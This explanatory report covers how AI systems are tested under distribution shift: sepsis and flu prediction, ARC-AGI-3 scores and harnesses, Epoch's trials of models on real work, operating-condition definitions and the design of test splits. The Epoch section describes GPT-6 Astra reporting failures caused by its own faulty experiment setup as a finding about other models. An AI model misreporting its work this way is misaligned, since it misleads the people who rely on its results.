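In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's lower accuracy to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. This looks like a shortcut, because a prescription is a good sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis and no longer needs the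 warning. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's therefore comes from a different ground truth, so the gap is not a clean measure of distribution shift.

Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated an average AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have inferred its own result from the average.

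Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still differed widely between sites, with a score of 14 at one and 37 at another, and at those settings only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

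Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, a figure the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported about two weeks late. Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball, but the system had still partly learned to detect winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season.

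After Google revised its Flu Trends system, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. A baseline that combined earlier CDC figures with the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's system. Each week's error also helped predict the next. A tester could have noticed both the better baseline and the predictable errors well before the problem made the news.

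Google's changes to its own search engine are a likelier cause than media scares about flu, which may have contributed but can't easily explain two years of errors. Google began to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These features probably led more healthy people to search for flu, which unintentionally changed what a flu search indicated.

Combining Google's estimates with the old CDC figures reduced the average error to 0.23 points, so the searches did contain useful information. *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a reply to other researchers, stressed that such problems were not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

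### What changes with language models

Both systems were narrow, whereas today's language models are trained on a much broader range of text. Fewer inputs will be wholly new to a model trained on text about thousands of political crises. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* says this broad training gives some resistance to mild changes in input, but warns that performance can drop abruptly after a severe change, such as a move to highly specialised jargon. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also lists unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error. Its example is the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which resembles a more common question with a different answer.

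Narrow training can leave a model unable to solve problems that differ from its training examples. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained two fairly small language models on artificial problems that took two reasoning steps. Both solved two-step problems perfectly but failed almost completely on problems with other numbers of steps. This is weak evidence about how well the strongest current models reason, but it is a warning to anyone who fine-tunes a model on one kind of crisis. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes how fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts. If 90% of the correct answers in the training examples happen to contain a date, a model may learn that dates make answers correct.

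Changes in base rates, concept change and reacting opponents remain almost the same problems for language models, because they are changes in the world. Training on many accounts of a missile that always feints right doesn't reveal that it will go left tomorrow. A language model may infer a changed rule from a few clues, but only if it receives them. Outcomes missing from the list of options are less of a problem, because a model that writes freely can describe an event that nobody listed. It can't do this if the user's form accepts only "yes" or "no".

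Underspecification is harder to check because few customers can retrain a large model fifty times. They may have to compare successive versions or models from different suppliers instead.

Failure is also harder to see. A language model can write as clearly about a country it gets badly wrong as about one it describes accurately, and that clarity may lead readers to trust it. Kuntz cites a study in which training on human preferences made a chatbot less likely to say that it didn't know an answer. It answered more questions, and more of its answers were wrong.

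Wording is another source of error. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of gene data and asked for the 20 most important genes in two slightly different ways. For some models the two lists were nearly identical, while for others they had hardly any genes in common. Each wording could produce very stable answers when repeated, so asking the same question ten times wouldn't have revealed the problem. The two requests differed a little in emphasis, which may explain part of the difference between the lists.

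Research reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that larger models were generally steadier, but that paraphrasing a question or reordering its answer options could still change their answers about politics and values. No wording is known to prevent this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 instructions to models that grade other models' work and found no type of wording that consistently made the graders agree more.

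The effect isn't universal. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to deal with first, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' priorities. This result is about overall rates, which can stay steady while individual answers change in opposite directions.

A tester should therefore measure the effect of wording for each model and question. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends separating sensitivity to wording from a model's ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a language model forecasts violence in the crisis-warning tool's 40 countries. If its answer changes for one country when the question is repeated exactly, and for six when the question is reworded, wording probably accounts for about five of the six changes.

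### Whether a good score still helps

There is strong evidence that ordinary test scores remain useful under distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but after a mathematical rescaling, a straight line predicted it from ordinary accuracy, often with an R² above 0.98. In one test, 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018, and the line's R² was 0.984.

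This result is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' because the two teams made different comparisons. Miller and colleagues found that strong models usually stayed ahead of weak ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary scores were almost identical. A buyer can reasonably expect a model that scored 95% to beat one that scored 70% in a new setting, but has much less reason to prefer 95.2% to 95.1%.

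The trend linking ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data also fails in some settings. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend for images of breast tissue from a new hospital, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. In their theory, the trend can also fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on shifted data. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), methods for predicting accuracy under shift failed on datasets with strong shortcuts.

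Political forecasting has several of these features. Records of violence are noisy, shortcuts such as press coverage are plentiful, and some of the people involved want the forecast to be wrong. Fitting the line also requires correct answers from the new setting, which a ministry won't have at the start of a new kind of crisis. The ministry can still use ordinary test scores to discard clearly weak tools, but Miller and colleagues' results don't indicate how many crises the crisis-warning tool would catch in a country that wasn't in its data.

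## How current models cope when nobody states the rules

A system with no data from a new domain could still do well there if it could work out the rules itself. The most direct test of that ability is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. It is a set of small video games that come without instructions.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player can rely on little except basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some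 pursue goals. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

To set a human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, and a typical person may well get stuck on several.

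The score depends on the number of actions. Let h be the number that a fairly typical successful person needed to finish a level, and a the number that the model needed:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1% for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. A model that beats the human figure earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels carry more weight, and the run ends if the model uses five times as many actions as the human baseline.

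Squaring makes the overall score easy to misread. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched people on 63% of the levels, by weight, and finished none of the others. A model that finished every level just before the cut-off would score 4%, so a score below 1% means the model left most levels unfinished.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 110 are hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the foundation's competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation had learned to be careful from its earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles on coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that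 the model's training data contained plenty of material from the benchmark.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the hidden games, the best result among four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next versions scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, according to the technology site The Decoder.

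In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted.

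These results show that AI can learn rules that nobody has told it. In April, the foundation wrote that the latest reasoning models had only a limited ability to handle new domains, but that judgment was out of date within about five months. It is still uncertain how general the skill is, because a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type, and hiding the test games only partly protects against this. But even a model trained this way would have to discover the rules of each hidden game by playing it.

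### The score belongs to the model and its harness

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already investigated why a harness could make so much difference. Its researchers were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to discard the oldest part.

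The researchers changed two settings to match how OpenAI runs the model in its own products. They kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and they used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. Because the public games are easier than the hidden ones, the 38.3% isn't comparable with official scores such as Opus 5's.

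OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. But the organisers' own tests of Astra on the hidden games, at several levels of reasoning effort, showed an even larger effect.

| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Hidden | 35.2% | 96.7% |
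| GPT-6 Astra, low | Hidden | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Hidden | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Hidden | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning it did, but with the other harness the amount hardly mattered. The model probably used much of its extra reasoning in the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out.

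A harness can also contain so much human help that the score no longer measures the model's own ability. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. People had supplied a strategy that suited the first game but didn't help in the second.

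According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between suppliers, and the other gives a better idea of what a customer would get.

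A ministry should therefore test the combination of model and harness that it will actually use. Suppose it replaces the crisis-warning tool with a language model that did well in tests that gave it two years of reports on each country. The ministry's own software keeps only the latest 175,000 characters. If a country generates 35,000 characters of reports a month, the model receives only the last five months of them. The average crisis in the tool's data also lasts five months, so by the end of an average crisis, the model no longer has the reports from before it began.

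### How the models find the rules

The organisers could follow Astra's progress through the notes it carried from one move to the next. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Another listed, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of two mechanisms.

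In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. People solve puzzles in much the same way, by guessing a rule, predicting what it implies, trying it and correcting the guess. But the human testers had no such software, so ARC Prize treats this trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

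*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) calls a program of this kind an executable world model, meaning a hypothesis about the environment written as runnable code. An agent can try out moves in the program before making them in the game. It can also easily check the hypothesis by replaying every move so far in the program and comparing the results with what happened in the game. If the program predicts that a block stops at a wall, but the block went through, the program's rule about walls is wrong.

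A successful replay proves less, because programs with different rules can reproduce the same history. Suppose the player has stepped on a red square twice, and a wall moved each time. One program has the rule that red squares move walls, and another has the rule that any coloured square does. Both reproduce the whole history, just as two different epidemics can produce the same early curve. The paper acknowledges that a complete check is generally unavailable when the environment is unknown at the start. In a game, though, the agent can settle this question in one move by stepping on a blue square.

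### What a game allows and a crisis does not

A foreign ministry can't send an army into a capital to find out whether a coup follows, and it couldn't undo the result. Its analysts can check theories against past events, but several may fit, and the analysts then have to wait for new events to rule some out.

The organisers stress that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single trial can be decisive. When chance plays a part, learning a rule takes many more cases. Suppose troops in the capital lead to violence 60% of the time under one theory of politics and 40% under a rival theory. An analyst who chose the theory that most cases supported would need about 65 independent cases to keep the risk of choosing wrongly to 5%. Even at the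 lower rate, 65 cases would include about 26 outbreaks of violence, and the crisis-warning tool's whole file has only 24 crises. A cleverer model can't remove this limit by reasoning harder about the same cases, although it may find other evidence that helps.

The games also signal success clearly by moving the player to the next level. Some have guards and patrols, but none has an opponent who studies the player and changes the rules in response. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well a model learns rules when conditions for learning them are unusually good.

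Results from other games suggest that knowing the rules isn't enough. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards and luck affects every attempt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Models know less about the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top players. When the research organisation Epoch AI had earlier models play a complicated board game repeatedly, it saw little evidence that they learned from experience (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). That test came before Astra, so it may understate what models can do now.

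### Unwritten rules at work

Offices have unstated rules too. A new employee has to work out what the employer considers a clear chart or a convincing experiment, often from a few examples. Epoch AI used its own work to test whether models could do this. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

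In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against a list of requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet. The top models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of these on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the work.

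The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Astra, which had almost perfectly mastered the hidden games, made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. OpenAI had found a similar error in its own model's ARC-AGI-3 score, where a fault in the test setup had looked like a weakness in the model.

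Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

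This is a small test by one employer, and its standard is strict. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore the ones on which models still fall short, and the score could understate progress if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered.

A harder test of open-ended work gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a new training technique that would match one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

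Assessing a political crisis is closer to these tasks than to the games. An analyst has to decide which questions matter and whether a surprising result reflects the country or a fault in the data. A language model that made Astra's mistake might report a fall in violence when the only change was that the government had cut off journalists' phones.

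## Stating the conditions of use and the claim to be tested

Before anyone tests a system, someone should write down its operating conditions and a claim about what it has to achieve under them. The operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are where, when and on what inputs people may use the system. The claim should be one that a test could show to be false. Testers who leave this until they have seen the results can choose conditions that include only the cases that went well.

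### Operating conditions in driving and aviation

The idea comes from self-driving cars. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car-industry standards body, quotes the usual definition. The operational design domain is the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on surroundings, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A motorway system's domain might include only dry weather and divided four-lane roads.

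ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for writing such conditions, groups them under three headings:

- scenery, such as roads, junctions and signs
- environment, such as weather, light and data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself

ISO calls for objective boundaries. In its example, light rain means less than 2.5 mm an hour. One condition can also depend on another, so the top speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Exact limits let the car detect that it is about to leave its permitted conditions in time to slow down, hand over to a driver or stop safely. ISO distinguishes the conditions a system was built for from those in the place where it will work, and expects that no written definition will cover everything that happens there.

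In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a description of the whole system and a more detailed description of the AI part. For the crisis-warning tool, the first would name the countries, the officials who receive the alarms and the decisions they may base on those alarms. The second would specify the number, language and length of the news reports fed into the model. EASA treats a correct and complete description as a prerequisite for good training data, because developers can't judge whether data are representative until they know what the data should represent. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

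### Where the gaps lie

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, represent the problem as a set of nested regions. The largest contains every case that could arise. Inside it are the cases that the operating conditions permit, then those that the data cover adequately, then those that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the permitted region. A rare European sign is permitted, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data cover well.

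An ordinary test reveals only some of these gaps.

| Gap | Example for the crisis-warning tool | Does an ordinary test reveal it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible but not permitted | A country outside the 40 | No | Refuse the case, or extend the conditions and test again |
| Permitted but missing from the data | One of the 40 countries during an internet shutdown | No | Collect such cases, or stop permitting them |
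| In the data but not learned | Election riots that the tool keeps missing | Yes, if the test has enough of them | Retrain or replace the model |

Permitted cases missing from the test data do the most to undermine a good score. Suppose the ministry permits the tool in all 40 countries all year, or 480 country-months, and governments shut down the internet in 60 of them. The test data contained no shutdowns. If the tool's 4% error rate holds for the other 420 country-months, it will make about 17 errors there. In the 60 shutdown months, it could make from 0 to 60. The overall error rate could be anything from 3.5% to 16%, and more test cases from the same source wouldn't narrow that range.

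### When nobody knows which conditions matter

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that even on roads, nobody can list every conceivable situation. But engineers can list most of the attributes that matter, such as rainfall, light and lane width, because they know how cameras and tyres work. They can then check that the operating conditions cover every attribute on the list. ASAM calls this completeness in a relative sense, since nobody can prove that the list itself is complete.

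The list of conditions also has to change with the domain. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, found that road attributes were not enough for self-driving farm machines. A harvester's conditions also have to cover soil, crop type, growth stage and the harvesting itself, because the work affects how fast and where the machine can move.

In politics, analysts may not know which attributes to list. An analyst may have no reason to record who guards polling stations until a reform gives the job to the army. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends operating conditions to AI in general, with categories that include the field of application, the people involved and how data enter and leave the system. This is a useful checklist for the tool and its users, but a ministry can't use it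 to work out which political conditions matter.

Khlaaf also argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. One objection is that people value general-purpose models because they can use them to ask questions nobody planned for. A ministry can allow for this by attaching conditions only to uses where someone will rely on the answer. Analysts can then explore ideas with the model freely, but using it for an evacuation warning would require specific conditions and a separate test.

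A political condition is useful only if two people would measure it the same way and could do so by the time the tool gives its answer. "A stable government" fails the first requirement, and "no secret change in the army's orders" fails the second. "The same head of government for at least 90 days" meets both, although it is only a rough substitute for stability.

### Three ways to set the boundary

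The first way is to list what is permitted and exclude everything else, which engineers call a restrictive definition. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses one. A restrictive definition is the safer default because, if someone forgets an item, people usually just can't use the tool in a case where it might have worked.

A restrictive list can still permit too much. Under ISO's rules, a broad entry includes every narrower condition it covers, so a list that permits "rainfall" also permits a downpour. Likewise, a ministry that permits use during "election periods" also permits it during an election that the army cancels halfway through the count. The list also can't exclude a change in something it doesn't mention. If it omits the army's role, a country whose army has just taken over the polling stations still meets every condition.

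A permissive definition lists the exclusions and permits everything else. It keeps the tool available in unexpected situations, which is when a ministry most wants help. It suits a well-understood domain with a few known weaknesses. In a poorly understood domain, the exclusions are mostly a record of past failures, and each new kind of event is permitted until something goes wrong. In ASAM's example, a permissive definition that omits lane width permits lanes 1.5 metres wide, which an ordinary car could hardly use. ASAM's requirements call for a mixture of the two forms. It released the OpenODD standard in April 2025.

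The third way is to derive the conditions from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded case as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new case x, let αᵢ(x) be the value of the function around recorded case i. The combined score is:

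α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded cases give x values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero, the case being checked scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It is within the conditions if its score reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that it would wrongly exclude no more than a stated share of the recorded cases it has held back. If some recorded cases are known to be unacceptable, the method shrinks the functions near them until those cases score low enough.

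The team tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operating conditions were already known. The data contained 622,110 recorded states for one part and 385,925 for the other. More than 99% of the cases that met the derived conditions were actually permitted. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of cases like the recorded ones, only 59% of all permitted cases for one part and 46% for the other met the derived conditions. The recorded flights did not cover large areas of the permitted region.

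The method's main advantage is that it detects combinations missing from the data. Suppose the crisis-warning tool's data include democracies with a free press and dictatorships with heavy censorship. A list that gives a separate range for each variable would also permit a democracy with heavy censorship, although the data contain none. In the aviation test, the simplest way of enclosing all the data in one shape without dents or holes wrongly accepted 55% of cases from a region the team had deliberately left out. The team's method accepted 4%, and under 1% when given examples of what to exclude.

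But as Christensen and colleagues stress, the result shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if they were recorded and excludes safe ones that weren't. The team didn't test the method under distribution shift, and the method would miss a concept change because the inputs would still look familiar. Someone also has to choose the variables, so the method can't supply an attribute that nobody thought of. With many political variables, 2,400 country-months containing 24 crises would cover the possible combinations very thinly.

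The three ways work best together. A ministry can start with a restrictive list, add the known exclusions, and then use the data to find permitted combinations that have no precedent. The data should only narrow the conditions, because a large number of past cases doesn't show that the tool handled them well.

### From a score to a claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard on assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement. It sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For an AI system, such a claim can take this form:

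*Version V, in harness H, does task T on cases from population P, scoring at least t on measure M, with confidence c, until date d, provided that assumptions A hold.*

If any of these is missing, the developers can explain away a bad result. The company Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate. Workado had made its claim for all types of text, but its model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, according to the summary in the Federal Register (2025). If the advertisement had named the population of texts it covered, the customers who were submitting marketing copy would have known that the figure didn't apply to them. The FTC's final order prohibits Workado from claiming that such products work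 unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the domain is "part of the claim itself" and not a qualification to add afterwards. They advise evaluators to start with the decision they need to make and then work out what evidence it requires. Starting with whatever data are available can lead to comparisons the data can't support. American regulators, for example, collect reports of crashes involving automated cars, but the reports don't include the distance driven. A company with ten crashes in a million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in 100,000 miles, even though it had twice as many crashes.

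The "evaluation contract" proposed by Lin and colleagues would specify the ability being tested, the number of opportunities to fail, the domain, how people record the results, and who controls the data. Control of the data is awkward because the company that runs a system usually has the best records but also an interest in the outcome. Lin and colleagues would let the company take part but have it disclose its methods so that others can check them. Their paper is a position statement based on automated driving, and they haven't yet tried the contract on a real evaluation.

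### The claim for the crisis-warning tool

The developers' "96% accurate" omits nearly every part of a testable claim. If the tool scored 90% next year, they could answer that the countries, the software or the definition of violence had changed, and nobody could prove them wrong. A full claim would look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, in the harness that supplies the previous 12 months of news reports |
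| Task | By the last day of each month, answer yes or no to whether serious political violence will break out next month |
| Population | All months in 2027, in the 40 named countries, that follow a month without such violence and meet the conditions below |
| Ground truth | At least 25 deaths from political violence, according to a named outside source, three months after the month ends |
| Measures | Share of new crises with an alarm in their first month; share of quiet months with a false alarm |
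| Thresholds | At least 50% of new crises; at most 3% of quiet months |
| Confidence | 95% for each threshold |
| Validity | Until 31 December 2027, or until anyone changes the model, the harness or the news supplier |
| Assumptions | New crises begin in much the same ways as those in the test data; few alarms lead to action that prevents violence |

The operating conditions go with it:

- **Permitted:** months with at least 200 news reports about the country, from at least five outlets, two of them outside government control.
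- **Excluded:** countries at war with another state, and months with an internet shutdown of more than seven days.
- **Data check:** the month's inputs must resemble the test data closely enough to pass a threshold that 95% of held-back cases would pass.
- **Permitted use:** an alarm may prompt an analyst's review, but no one may order an evacuation on the alarm alone.
- **Not checked by anyone:** whether the tool works after a change in the army's role, when a government plants false reports to mislead it, or when the violence has a cause that is absent from the test data, such as a famine.

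The claim covers only new crises because the ministry wants to predict those. It includes the limit on false alarms because a tool that always answered "yes" would catch every crisis.

The line for unchecked conditions is only a disclaimer without a rule for what to do when one of them changes. The ministry could name an analyst to watch each one. If the army's role does change, that analyst marks the tool's answers for the country as untested until someone has examined them. The line can't include conditions that nobody has thought of, so the analysts should add to it whenever an event surprises them. Testers can also use the written conditions to generate test cases, and the ministry needs a way to check that the conditions still hold while the tool is in use.

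If crises continue at the past rate, 2027 will bring only about five new ones, too few to confirm or refute a 50% threshold. Most of the evidence will have to come from earlier cases, which are relevant only if we assume that new crises resemble them.

Strict conditions can also make a claim true but nearly useless, because wars and internet shutdowns often accompany the violence that the ministry wants to predict. Suppose the conditions exclude only 10% of the country-months in the test, but those months include the start of nine of the 24 crises. If the tool catches nine of the other 15, it scores 60% and meets its threshold. Yet the ministry would have had valid warnings of only nine of the 24 crises, or 38%. The claim should therefore also state what shares of past months and past crises the conditions exclude.

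## Designing tests that go beyond the familiar data

Developers usually pick test cases at random from past data. In a poorly understood domain, this overstates how well a system will perform, because new cases may differ from past ones in ways that a random sample doesn't show. Testers can get a more realistic score by withholding whole blocks of past data from the system, and then changing known cases or inventing new ones.

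### Why a random split flatters a system

Suppose the crisis-warning tool's developers split the 2,400 country-months at random into ten groups. They trained the tool on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. If a crisis lasted five months, the chance that all five landed in the same group is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, so when the tool was tested on one of those months, its training data almost certainly included others from the same crisis. The tool could then identify violent months by matching them to a crisis already in its data, which won't work for a new crisis.

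Random splits can also overstate a model's accuracy when the data come from neighbouring places. *RainCheck* (2026) predicted daily rainfall in Bangladesh from the calendar. One model's R² was 0.19 on a random split, 0.08 on later years and −0.01 at weather stations absent from its training data. The last score is no better than guessing the average. Rain at one station often means rain at others on the same day, so the training data in the random split contained information about rainfall in the test data.

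Testing on a random split can also lead to choosing the wrong model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models that predict a ship's fuel use. The family of models that did better on a random split did worse when tested on the last 20% of the records.

A tester also cannot correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of ad-click prediction, the random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 compared with one future test period and by almost nothing compared with another.

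### Holding out whole blocks

The cheapest alternatives need no new data, only retraining.

| What the testers hold out | Procedure for the crisis-warning tool | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Later periods | Train on the first four years, test on the fifth | Patterns that fade, changed base rates, concept change |
| Whole regions | Train on nine groups of neighbouring countries, test on the tenth, then rotate | Reliance on facts about particular countries |
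| Whole sources | Train without one news agency, then test on its reports alone | Shortcuts in one source's style or coverage |
| Whole types of event | Train without election riots, then test on them | Inability to recognise a new kind of crisis |

Holding out later periods comes closest to real use, since a ministry always applies the tool to the future, but it leaves the same countries in both the training and test data. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that 75% of the loans in one dataset had records both before and after the cut-off, and that this overlap still raised scores. Testing on the same countries is realistic if the ministry will keep using the tool in those 40 countries, but misleading if it plans to add another.

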